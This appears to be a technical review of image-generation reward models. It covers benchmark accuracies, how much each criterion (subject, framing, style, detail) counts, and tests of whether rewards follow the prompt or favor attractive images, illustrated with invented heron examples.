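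Ma and colleagues report that, on newer generators, HPSv3 has a Spearman correlation of 0.94, HPS v2 0.87, PickScore 0.81 and ImageReward 0.77. The beauty predictor, which does not take the prompts as input, reaches 0.76. If better generators also tend to make prettier pictures, a measure of beauty alone will rank them fairly well.

The judge model in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) learned from more than 130,000 images rated by people with art training. Its rankings of generators correlate with expert rankings at 0.89 for image quality and at 0.86 to 0.89 for how well the images match the prompt. These are strong results for comparing generators, but they don't measure how well the judge chooses between two images from the same generator.

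### Benchmarks for current reward models

Separate benchmarks let researchers compare reward models on data that none of the models' developers collected. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of images in which one is better for a known reason. Some pairs test whether an image follows the prompt, for example by showing the right number of objects. Others test safety or visible faults, for example by pairing a normal picture of a hand with a distorted copy. On the bias test, a reward model should give nearly equal scores to images of people from different demographic groups in the same occupation.

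In MJ-Bench, an image wins only if its score is higher by a set margin, and smaller gaps count as ties. Chen and colleagues report accuracy with ties counted as errors and with ties left out. For HPS v2.1, an update of HPS v2, accuracy on prompt adherence is 47.3% with ties as errors and 70.1% without ties. PickScore gets 58.8% and 64.6%, so which model is more accurate depends on how ties are treated. Reward units are arbitrary, which makes it hard to choose a margin that is fair to both models.

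With ties left out, HPS v2.1 is right on 93.5% of pairs that test visible faults, but on only 41.3% of pairs that test safety. PickScore and ImageReward are also below 50% on safety, so all three give the harmful image the higher score more often than not. An average over all the pairs would hide this difference.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports more recent MJ-Bench scores for its judge, 60.6% on adherence and 82.2% on safety. These are macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the possible answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the older accuracies. Fine-tuning a model only on yes-or-no questions about single images lowered its safety score from 73.1% to 49.4% when it had to compare two images.

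*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses images from stronger generators, including GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4. Nine AI judges first compared every pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which at least 90% of the judgments agreed. Three professional labelers then rated the remaining pairs, and Hu and colleagues dropped those without a clear human preference. The text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, on which people agree 95.3% of the time.

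Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, tested newer models on this benchmark and on GenAI-Bench, an older set of preference pairs. Their model, RubricRM, writes criteria and weights for each prompt before it scores the two images. They also made a smaller version of GenAI-Bench with only the pairs where three experts all agreed with the original label.

| Model | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, checked labels | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image |
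|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 68.8% | 78.1% | 55.0% |
| PickScore | 70.0% | 79.2% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 81.0% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 74.1% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 84.8% | 74.4% |

Hu and colleagues tested ImageReward, which isn't in this comparison, on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and it got 54.0%. They suggest that older reward models do poorly because they were trained on images from much weaker generators. That would fit the results for PickScore, which beats GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench but loses to it by almost 10 points on the newer benchmark. HPSv3 shows the same reversal against Gemini 3 Flash. It gets 76.9% on its own HPDv3 test, where Kao and colleagues report 65.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, but it trails on Multimodal RewardBench 2 by 60.2% to 70.8%.

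For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for AI judges and pairs that were hard for people. The gap in accuracy between people (95.3%) and models (74.4%) is therefore larger than it would be on ordinary pairs. On GenAI-Bench, by contrast, using checked labels raises every model's measured accuracy by roughly 8 to 11 points, though the models are unchanged.

Accuracy also depends on whether a model sees the two images together. When *VIEScore2* (2026) had the newer GPT-5.6-terra score each image separately, its accuracy on the text-to-image pairs was only 61.4%. The model gave both images the same score in 285 of the 1,000 pairs and gave unreadable answers for another 59.

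The overall score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 overstates how well a model can select the best of several images from one generator. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. For the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. The benchmark still seems to predict how useful a model is for selection. When GPT-5 chose among eight images from FLUX, the score on a separate test of generated images rose from 73% to 79%.

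### Right choices for the wrong reason

A reward model can predict human choices from a feature that is only correlated with the one people care about. Suppose labelers compare pairs of heron images and always choose the one with sound anatomy, and in 80% of the pairs that image also has warmer light. A reward model that scores images only by their light will be right 80% of the time. Testing it on held-out comparisons from the same source doesn't expose the mistake, because light and anatomy are correlated in those pairs too.

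Another reward model might score images directly on anatomy but make random mistakes on 20% of pairs, which would give it the same held-out accuracy as the first model. On pairs where the heron with correct anatomy has the colder light, the first model would always be wrong, while this one would still be right 80% of the time.

Su and colleagues found evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee good visual understanding in a reward model. HPSv3 gets 66.8% on ImageReward's comparisons, more than ImageReward itself. But it does substantially worse on Su and colleagues' tests of visual understanding than the vision-language model it was trained from.

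## Estimating how much each criterion counts

People can judge the same pair of images once overall and once on each criterion. If the image with the better anatomy usually wins overall, and the image with the better style wins only about half the time, anatomy probably matters more to these people. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can't show how much each criterion matters.

### Six attributes and an overall rating

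Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, collected judgments of this kind. They took prompts from PartiPrompts, a public set of test prompts, and generated images with 14 open generators, though their appendix names 15. More than 40 AI researchers rated about 30 pairs each, which makes roughly 1,200 pairs. On a five-step scale, they marked which image was better overall and on six attributes:

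- Aesthetics is which image looks better.
- Composition is whether the image has the locations and counts that the prompt asks for.
- Style covers "stylistic/color details".
- Artifacts are sparkles or unrendered patches, but not deformed objects.
- Anatomy is the shape of bodies and objects, without deformed or missing parts.
- Object adherence is whether the requested objects are there.

Nobody rated viewpoint or distance, so the results can't show how much framing counts.

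Aesthetics and every other attribute except object adherence correlated strongly with the overall rating. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people may care relatively little whether the requested objects are present. Composition and object adherence were also closely linked, as one would expect, since an object must be present to be correctly placed.

The researchers then asked vision-language models the same questions. As with people, GPT-4o's overall ratings followed its aesthetic ratings, but its ratings on the six attributes were only weakly related to each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, unlike people's, were closely tied to object adherence. Yet both models agreed with people's overall ratings about as well as specialized reward models did, with correlations of 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Claude, compared with 0.50 for PickScore and 0.40 for both ImageReward and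 HPS v2. These vision-language models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh the attributes differently.

Part of the difference between people and models may come from how the researchers asked the questions. The raters filled in all seven answers for a pair on one screen, so a good overall impression could raise all the other marks. The language models got each question in a separate prompt, which alone would tend to make their answers less closely related to one another.

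Only one person rated each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed about it. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead measured agreement on each generator, which shows that raters tended to favor the same generators but not that they saw the same faults in a picture. Inconsistent ratings also weaken correlations, so an attribute that people rate carelessly will look less important than it is. For example, if two ratings would correlate at 0.8 without any noise, and 40% of the variation in each is noise, the measured correlation is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

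Using AI researchers as raters is probably a smaller problem. On part of the data, their ratings correlated with those of college students at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute. Elo ratings computed from their overall choices also correlated at 0.87 with those of ImgSys, a public voting site.

### A regression on three criteria

A correlation compares one criterion at a time with the overall choice. If images with good style usually have good anatomy too, style will correlate with the overall choice even among people who look only at anatomy. Regression is meant to separate their effects by estimating a weight for every criterion at once.

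Suppose labelers judge many pairs on subject, framing, style and overall preference, and the fitted model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(1.2 × subject + 0.3 × framing + 0.9 × style)

Each criterion has the value 1 if image A is better on it, −1 if image B is better, and 0 for a tie. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum as the gap between the scores. These invented weights give the following predictions:

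| Image A compared with image B | Gap | Probability that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Better subject, otherwise tied | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Better style, otherwise tied | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Better framing, otherwise tied | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Better style, worse framing | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Better style and framing, worse subject | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, image A could be a watercolor of a flamingo seen close up from below, and image B a photograph of a distant heron. For the heron prompt, these weights predict that the two images are equally likely to be preferred.

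The formula is a plain weighted sum, so framing counts the same whatever else is in the picture. But real labelers may stop caring about framing once they see the wrong bird. The weights are also averages across labelers, and they reflect whatever instructions those labelers had.

The same regression can estimate a reward model's weights if the model's choices replace the labelers' as the outcome. Suppose those weights are 0.5 for subject, 0.1 for framing and 1.4 for style. Labelers would prefer an image with the better subject and the worse style 57% of the time, while the reward model would pick it only about 29% of the time. Parthasarathy and colleagues could have made a comparison like this because they had human attribute ratings and reward scores for the same pairs, but they compared the reward models only with the overall rating.

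### How weights can mislead

Regression can't separate the effects of two criteria that always favor the same image. Suppose the image with the better framing also has the better style in every pair. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1.2 in the example. Weights of 0.3 for framing and 0.9 for style fit exactly as well as 0.9 and 0.3, or 2.0 and −0.8. But for a new pair in which A has the better style and B the better framing, these three sets of weights give probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.06 that A is preferred. In real data, two criteria rarely agree on every pair, but the more often they agree, the more the estimated weights depend on the few pairs in which they disagree.

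A criterion's weight is also hard to estimate when few pairs differ on it. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 pairs differ in subject, that those 20 are tied on everything else, and that the image with the better subject wins 15 of them. The estimated weight is ln(15/5), or 1.10. It would be 0.62 with 13 wins and 1.73 with 17. A change of two votes can therefore make subject look less important than style or nearly twice as important.

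Correlations are affected even more, because they depend on how often the two images in a pair differ on a criterion. Suppose the true weight of subject stays at 1.2 and people choose at random when the subjects are equally good. Subject then correlates with the overall choice at 0.38 if half the pairs differ in subject, but at only 0.08 if 2% do. This could explain some of the weak result for object adherence. If both images in most pairs showed the requested objects, people had few chances to reject an image that lacked them.

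Weights also depend on units, since a one-step difference on a five-point scale isn't equivalent to a win in a pairwise comparison. The weight of a rated quality can include the effect of an unrated one that occurs with it, such as the attractiveness of a face. To measure the causal effect of framing, researchers would need pairs of images that differ only in framing.

### Four scores from one model

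For MPS, Zhang and colleagues collected separate judgments on a much larger scale. Three people judged each of 918,315 image pairs on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. The images came from nine generators, and 80% of the pairs had images from two different generators, so here too a reward model could often rely on how each generator's images tend to look.

MPS is one network that can give four different scores, depending on which dimension the user requests. A short list of words stands for each dimension. For aesthetics the list is light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. For the match with the prompt it is quantity, attributes, position, number and location. MPS compares every word of the prompt with the chosen list and averages the results into a relevance value. It then builds a condition mask M, with 0 for each relevant word and −∞ for each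 word below a threshold, and adds it inside the cross-attention step:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

Q comes from the image, K comes from the words of the prompt, and d is the dimension of their vectors. The softmax turns −∞ into zero attention, so the image features can attend only to the remaining words. With the heron prompt, the aesthetics mask would probably keep "watercolor". None of the lists includes viewpoint or distance, so it's hard to say which mask would keep "from below", though "position" is the closest match.

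The masked words still have some influence, because the last step multiplies the result by a vector for the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues added this vector in case masking left a short prompt with no relevant words.

Zhang and colleagues also tested older models on the four kinds of human judgment:

| Model | Overall | Aesthetics | Match with prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
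| Beauty predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| ImageReward | 67.5% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

PickScore and ImageReward agreed with human judgments of detail, which cover faults such as distorted hands and faces, on fewer than 60% of pairs. Either they learned little about such faults, or the overall choices they were trained on rarely depended on them. CLIP and the beauty predictor each nearly equaled MPS on the one dimension they suit, though neither was trained on these labels. The figures for HPS and HPS v2 differ by at most 0.01 points in all four columns, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

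Adding the mask raised accuracy on detail from 58.8% to 85.2%, but that comparison overstates its benefit. The network receives the requested dimension only through the mask, so the version without it had to use one score for all four questions. Four separately trained models are a fairer comparison, and they reached 76.8% on detail. Accuracy on overall preference barely changed, from 74.1% without the mask to 74.2% with it.

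A user of MPS can see that an image scores well on aesthetics and badly on detail. But MPS predicts the overall score directly instead of adding up the other three scores, so the scores don't show how much each quality counts.

### Yes-or-no questions with learned weights

*VisionReward* shows the trade-off between criteria. Labelers gave about three million answers to its yes-or-no questions about 48,000 images from ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, and agreed with each other 89% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the same questions. An image's reward is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". The weights come from a logistic regression on 44,000 human comparisons from HPD v2 and ImageReward.

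Some weights came out negative, which would mean that people prefer images with a given fault. The researchers checked each answer against human preference and attributed the negative weights to correlations among the answers. Their solution was to set negative weights to zero and fit the rest again until the weights stopped changing. Here is a selection from the result:

| Question | Correlation with preference | Weight |
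|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.205 | 0.583 |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.210 | 0.131 |
| Does the image avoid being blurry? | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0 |
| Are the colors beautiful? | 0.115 | 0 |

Avoiding blur correlates with preference almost as strongly as matching the prompt does, but its weight is 36 times smaller. Several other questions concern clarity, coarseness and fragmentation, and a blurry image fails many of them at once, so the regression can divide the penalty among them in many ways. The small weight therefore doesn't mean that people hardly mind blur.

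The large weight for the prompt is also hard to compare with the others because a separate model, VQAScore, answers that question, and it normally gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If the probability goes into the sum unrounded, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.24 to the reward. A change from an unclear main subject to a prominent one adds 0.20 across two questions. If a prompt asks for a tiny heron on a distant shore, the correct image would need a VQAScore probability at least 0.085 higher than that of an image with a prominent heron to make up for the difference.

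A question can also have a weight of zero because the model answers it badly. The question of whether the hands in an image are essentially correct has a weight of zero, and the model answered it correctly in only 26% of test cases. People may care a great deal about hands, but the regression can't measure that from such inaccurate answers.

Making the weights readable lowers accuracy only slightly. VisionReward picked the human choice on 81.7% of HPD v2 test comparisons, against 83.3% for HPS v2. On 500 new pairs from a single generator, with ties left out, VisionReward got 59.5% and PickScore got 57.6%, but that lead is too small to mean much with so few pairs. Fitting the weights takes little data. Accuracy on HPD v2 was already 77.6% with 200 comparisons, and it stopped improving at about 4,000.

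### Marked regions and words

A low score for prompt adherence doesn't show which part of the prompt the generator missed. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) collected this detail for about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Three labelers per image clicked on the places that looked implausible or didn't fit the prompt, and on the words of the prompt that the image left out or got wrong. They also scored each image for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the scores, the marked words and a heat map of the marked places for new images.

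This format can record a framing error even though nobody listed framing as a criterion. If the prompt specifies a heron seen "from below" and the image shows it at eye level, a labeler can click on those words in the prompt. The error is harder to mark on the image, because a wrong viewpoint affects all of it.

Researchers can use the marks to check whether a low score has a visible reason. Liang and colleagues also had a generator redraw only the regions predicted to be faulty. But the marks don't show how much each fault affects the overall score. A misshapen leg and a smudge in the background may get one click each, so estimating their effects would again require a regression.

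### Written rules with weights

MPS and VisionReward depend on criteria that researchers chose in advance. In AutoRubric-T2I, from May 2026, Kao and colleagues derive the criteria from the comparisons themselves. They give Gemini 3 Flash 256 pairs with known winners, and it writes an explanation of each choice and turns the explanations into general rules. A second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, estimates the probability that an image satisfies each rule. Logistic regression on the same 256 pairs then gives every rule a weight w, and the reward is

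r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p is the probability for each rule. An added penalty on the total size of the weights pushes those of redundant rules to zero, and the method keeps about 20 rules with positive weights. Gemini then looks at pairs that these rules get wrong and proposes new ones, for up to ten rounds.

On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the smaller Qwen3-VL was 62.5% accurate with rules learned from HPDv3 pairs and 59.4% accurate when it compared the two images directly. HPSv3 also scored 59.4%. But on HPDv3's own test set, HPSv3 was right on 74.0% of pairs and the rules on 63.9%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the best set of rules improved on direct comparison by 0.6 points, from 70.8% to 71.4%. Scoring one image with the rules takes about 20 model calls instead of one.

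Kao and colleagues print the learned rules, so anyone can read what the reward is supposed to favor. In the HPDv3 set for the smaller Qwen3-VL, a rule about realistic and sophisticated lighting has the largest weight, 1.52. The rule that an image "must include all primary subjects requested in the prompt" has a weight of only 0.10. Comparing these two weights exaggerates the preference for lighting over subject, because two other rules also penalize omitting requested objects. The three weights add up to 0.62, and other rules, on descriptors and recognizable subjects, overlap with them too.

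Some rules don't describe a property that a single image can have. In the set learned from Pick-a-Pic, one rule, with a weight of 0.36, is that a wrong subject is a worse error than wrong framing. Qwen3-VL has to estimate whether a single image "satisfies" this, and it's unclear what a yes would mean. A more usable rule, with a weight of 0.07, requires the image to follow framing such as "whole body" when the prompt asks for it. That weight may not reflect how much people value framing, since the 256 pairs may include very few in which framing made the difference.

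Kao and colleagues found that keeping only positive weights improved accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 by about one point. A negative weight lowers an image's reward when the image satisfies a rule, which makes the list of rules hard to interpret. As in VisionReward, though, removing negative weights makes the list look tidier than the underlying fit.

### When finer feedback helps

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that a reward model often learned no more from a dozen ratings of an image than from one. They used about 5,000 images, for which nine people each had rated how satisfied they were with the picture for a given purpose, such as a T-shirt or a slide. One reward model learned to predict the average satisfaction rating directly. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as "distorted", "photorealistic" or whether the image showed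 the prompt's actions correctly, and then combined them with linear weights.

The direct model predicted held-out ratings better, and its advantage grew once Collins and colleagues counted the cost of collecting every attribute. But the attributes came from two AI systems rather than people, so labels that didn't match what people see may have made the detailed models less accurate.

The direct model's lead also disappeared in a second test. People compared images selected by the direct model with images selected by the most detailed model. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure the other 49.5%.

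To find out what went wrong, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with good-or-bad labels from a fixed decision tree, which checked whether an image was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A reward model trained on exactly these three attributes now beat the one trained only on the good-or-bad labels. Adding the other five quality attributes helped little. Accuracy dropped sharply when the model was trained with only attributes that the tree didn't use.

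So the finer labels helped when they were accurate and covered the qualities behind the choice. The artificial test guaranteed both, because the tree used the same AI-supplied attributes as the reward model. Neither is guaranteed with real preferences, and a model that judges images only through a list of attributes misses whatever the list leaves out. For example, none of the eight quality attributes covers viewpoint, so if a labeler preferred the heron because it was seen from below, that reason could affect the final score only through the ratings of how well the image matched the prompt. MPS avoids this loss because it learns the overall choice separately, but it doesn't show the trade-off.

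Finer feedback also takes longer to collect. In the comparisons that Collins and colleagues timed, an overall judgment took 53 seconds on average. Judging the eight quality attributes took between 13 and 56 seconds each and 186 seconds in total, about as long as three and a half overall judgments. For "funny", people said they were unsure 98.6% of the time.

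## Testing whether the reward follows the prompt

A reward model may score a close view of a heron higher because the prompt specified one, or because the model scores close views higher under any prompt. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations if most of the test prompts suit close views. A more direct test is to keep the images fixed and change one instruction in the prompt.

### Two images and two prompts

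We can test whether the reward follows the prompt by scoring two equally good watercolors of a heron, one close up and one distant, under the same two prompts. The rewards below are invented.

| Prompt | Close-up image | Distant image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a watercolor of a heron, close up" | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "a watercolor of a heron, from afar" | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The close-up wins both times, so the reward model picks the wrong image for the second prompt. But its lead is smaller there, so the request may have had some effect. To measure it, split the reward for prompt c and image x into three parts:

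r(c, x) = a(x) + f(c) + m(c, x)

Here a depends on the image alone, f depends on the prompt alone, and m depends on how the two go together. Each gap compares two images under one prompt, so f cancels. Both gaps involve the same two images, so subtracting one gap from the other cancels a as well. The result, D, contains only the part that follows the prompt:

D = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the request would have a D of zero. In this example, the average of the two gaps, 0.6, is the model's average preference for the close-up across these prompts. Each request moves the gap away from that average by half of D, or 0.2. The model scores the right image higher under both prompts only if half of D is larger than the average gap, so D would have to exceed 1.2. A reward model's scores can therefore shift in the right direction for "from afar" and still be higher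 for the close-up.

One pair of images isn't enough to show that the reward follows the prompt. The second gap is half the first, which would also happen if the words "from afar" shrank every gap between images. Researchers can check for this by including pairs in which the model scores the distant image higher, because shrinking would make D negative there.

The same test works for subject and style. For subject, the images could show a heron and a flamingo in the same pose, with one prompt for each bird. For style, they could show the same scene as a watercolor and as a photograph. The images needn't be equally attractive, since the subtraction removes any general preference, but they should differ only in what the prompt changes. If the distant heron also stands in mist, a model that links "from afar" with mist will have a positive D without responding to distance. Style is the hardest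 to isolate, because changing the medium also changes color, texture and detail.

Suppose D averages 0.4 over 100 pairs of different scenes, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√100, or 0.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. With 25 pairs it would run from about 0 to 0.8. If the true average is 0.4, about 50 pairs give an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. To detect with the same reliability that a model follows style better than framing, by a difference of 0.2, would take almost 400 pairs for each.

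Reward units are arbitrary, so D can't be compared between reward models. A measure that can be compared is the share of pairs on which a model picks the right image under both prompts. Random scores would get both right 25% of the time, and a model that ignored the prompt would never get both right.

### Asking a question instead of predicting a preference

Kirstain and colleagues reported in 2023 that when PickScore and CLIP disagreed on a validation pair, PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes even though it followed the prompt less closely. They showed examples but didn't count how often this happened.

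*Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested an alternative called VQAScore, which requires no preference data. A model trained to answer questions about pictures receives the image and the question "Does this figure show '{text}'?", with the prompt in place of "{text}". The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

Li and colleagues used DALL·E 3 and SD-XL to generate nine images each for 800 prompts. Three people rated every image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt. For each scoring method, the table shows how much higher the average rating was for the top-scoring image of the nine than for one picked at random.

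| Score used to pick | DALL·E 3 | SD-XL |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| ImageReward | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| PickScore | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| VQAScore | +0.22 | +0.27 |
| The human ratings themselves | +0.57 | +0.64 |

Li and colleagues describe VQAScore as two to three times as effective as the other scores. That fits the average over the two generators, but VQAScore was nearly four times as effective as PickScore for DALL·E 3 and less than twice as effective for SD-XL. The difference was largest on prompts that involved counting, comparison or logic, where VQAScore raised the DALL·E 3 rating by 0.30 and PickScore by 0.05. With only three SD-XL images to choose from, VQAScore and PickScore raised the rating by almost the same amount, 0.14 and 0.12.

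The raters judged only how well the images matched the prompt. PickScore and ImageReward also try to predict how attractive people find an image, and people might have found the images that VQAScore picked less attractive. VQAScore also miscounted large groups of objects, missed small details and misread ambiguous prompts. In one case it took "towards the left" to mean the swan's left instead of the viewer's.

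Developers have since combined the two kinds of score, as *VisionReward* does. Ban and colleagues keep the preference reward for general visual quality and add two scores, one for requested content and one that penalizes unwanted additions.

### One image and two prompts

Su and colleagues tested reward models by keeping one image and changing the prompt. The model passes an item if the image scores higher with a correct description than with an incorrect one, so guessing would get 50%. They built the items from existing tests of visual understanding, four of which appear here:

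| Model | Object or attribute added | Attributes swapped | Position | Same things, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.9% | 71.9% | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| ImageReward | 96.1% | 83.9% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| PickScore | 81.6% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 54.6% |
| HPS v2 | 91.9% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| HPSv3 | 79.9% | 72.1% | 85.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no preference training | 98.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 83.4% |

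The four older models usually scored an image lower when the prompt mentioned something that wasn't there, but they were at chance on object positions. HPSv3 did far better than the older models on position, but worse than Qwen2.5-VL on all four tests. Su and colleagues attribute this gap to preference training, though part of it could come from the base model, since HPSv3 was probably built on the older Qwen2-VL.

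This test cancels out any part of the score that depends only on the image, but not any part that depends only on the prompt. In the heron example, the close-up scores 1.4 with the right prompt and 1.1 with the wrong one, and the distant image scores 0.7 and 0.6. The reward model passes both items because each image scores higher with its own prompt, but it would pick the wrong image for "from afar", where the close-up scores 1.1 and the distant image 0.7.

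The opposite can happen too. If both rewards under "from afar" were 1 point higher, the close-up would score 2.1 with the wrong prompt and fail, while D would still be 0.4. Ordinary preference training doesn't constrain such offsets, which can be large. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) generated 20 images per prompt with several generators and found that the prompt influenced the range of preference scores more than the generator did.

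Some of the near-chance results may therefore reflect arbitrary offsets. Offsets could also inflate other results. The wrong prompt in the first column always contains something extra, so a model that scored longer prompts lower would pass without using the image. Scoring two images under two prompts would remove both problems. Researchers could run this full test on the data in the last column, which comes from Winoground, because each Winoground item already has two images and two captions.

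Su and colleagues also trained on same-image pairs, which share an image but differ in prompt. Neither lighter fine-tuning nor averaging the trained weights with the original ones had preserved visual understanding without a substantial loss elsewhere. Mixing same-image pairs with ordinary preference pairs improved both visual understanding and the prediction of human choices. Using the resulting reward model to select among generated images raised results on GenEval, a test of objects, attributes and their relations, by 4.0% on average. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) had earlier trained generators directly on images that each had a matching and a mismatched prompt.

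### Tests of framing

The position column is the closest these results come to a test of framing. It comes from a test called WhatsUp, in which some prompts place an object in part of the frame, such as the top left, and others place one object above another. Su and colleagues list no category for viewing distance or angle. A model could therefore do well on all their tests without distinguishing between a heron seen from below and one seen at eye level.

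Distance would be fairly easy to add. Cropping a large painting of a heron in a landscape gives a close-up with the same bird, brushwork and light. The crop needs enough pixels, or the two images will differ in sharpness as well as distance. A view from below is harder because cropping can't produce it, but researchers could render a three-dimensional scene from two camera positions.

### Requests for unattractive images

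A reward model that strongly favors beauty should fail most clearly when the prompt asks for something ugly. Guo, Qian and colleagues tested this in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025), a position paper since retitled *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for flaws such as blur, dull color or poor lighting. Generators then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewrite, and reward models scored both images against the rewrite.

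A large vision-language model judged which image matched the rewritten prompt better. On a sample of 40 images, it agreed with people 92% of the time, excluding ties. BLIP picked the better match in 96.5% of pairs, CLIP in 91.3%, PickScore in 85.1%, ImageReward in 76.2% and HPS v2.1 in 56.5%. HPSv3 picked it in 38.1%, which means it usually scored the worse match higher. ImageReward started from BLIP, which suggests that its preference training, rather than the difficulty of the prompts, lowered its accuracy.

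Guo and colleagues also generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt specified the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a bias because the two images in each pair differed little except in expression.

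These results show which image scores higher, but not whether the prompt has no effect on the HPSv3 score or too small an effect. Under the original captions, the deliberately flawed images from Nano Banana scored an average of 9.4 points below the ordinary ones on HPSv3. Rewriting the prompt would have to shift that gap by more than 9.4 points for the flawed images to score higher on average. Guo and colleagues calculated all four scores needed for D but reported the results under each prompt separately.

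They argue that average taste shouldn't override what a particular user asks for. A developer could reasonably default to attractive pictures when a prompt leaves the matter open, since most people who type a short prompt may want one, but these prompts explicitly asked for the flaws.

The low scores may also partly reflect the HPD v2 instructions, which told annotators to put an image's appeal ahead of its match to the prompt. HPSv3 was trained partly on the resulting labels, so a model that marks down a blurred heron when the user asked for blur may have learned that rule correctly. PickScore, which was trained on people's judgments of images for their own prompts, did much better. But the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the instructions were the cause.

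The results for real paintings are harder to interpret. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73 even though its prompt mentioned Fauvism, while ordinary Nano Banana images averaged 12.1. About 10,000 other artworks also scored below generated images on some reward models. But the paintings and the generated images had different prompts, so their scores have no common baseline. Comparing each painting with a conventional picture of the same scene under the same prompt would provide better evidence.

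### A penalty on detail

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, report what looks like the reverse fault. They argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give richly detailed images scores that are too low. Their explanation treats CLIP's score as a ratio of amounts of information:

CLIP score ≈ S / √(T × (S + E))

T is the information in the prompt, S is the information that the image shares with it, and E is the rest of the information in the image. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. With 5 extra units in the image, the score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 extra units, it falls to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50, although the image still shows everything the user asked for. The formula is only an analogy, since CLIP compares vectors and doesn't measure information, but it illustrates how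 reeds and morning mist could lower the score for "a heron".

Ba and colleagues had a language model add detail to 800 short prompts and ran both versions through six generators. The images from the longer prompts got lower average scores from CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore for all six generators. PickScore's average dropped by only 0.02 to 0.29 points, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the image from the short prompt would have a 50.5% to 57% chance of being preferred.

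Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed images were better and didn't have people rank them against the plain ones. In 75% of pairs in another of their tests, PickScore chose the detailed image over the one a Pick-a-Pic user had preferred, which suggests that it doesn't penalize detail in general. But those detailed images came from a newer generator, so their overall quality may have outweighed any penalty.

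Their proposed remedy stops rewarding a closer match above a threshold θ:

C = min(CLIP score / θ, 1)

Ba and colleagues used this value to label the ordinary images and labeled every detailed image 1. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the detailed image in 100% of test pairs, possibly because it had learned to recognize the newer generator. When they combined it with a second model that scores only the image, accuracy on Pick-a-Pic users' actual choices was 66.4%, compared with 74.8% for PickScore. The higher overall accuracy they report therefore comes from pairs whose winner they had assumed.

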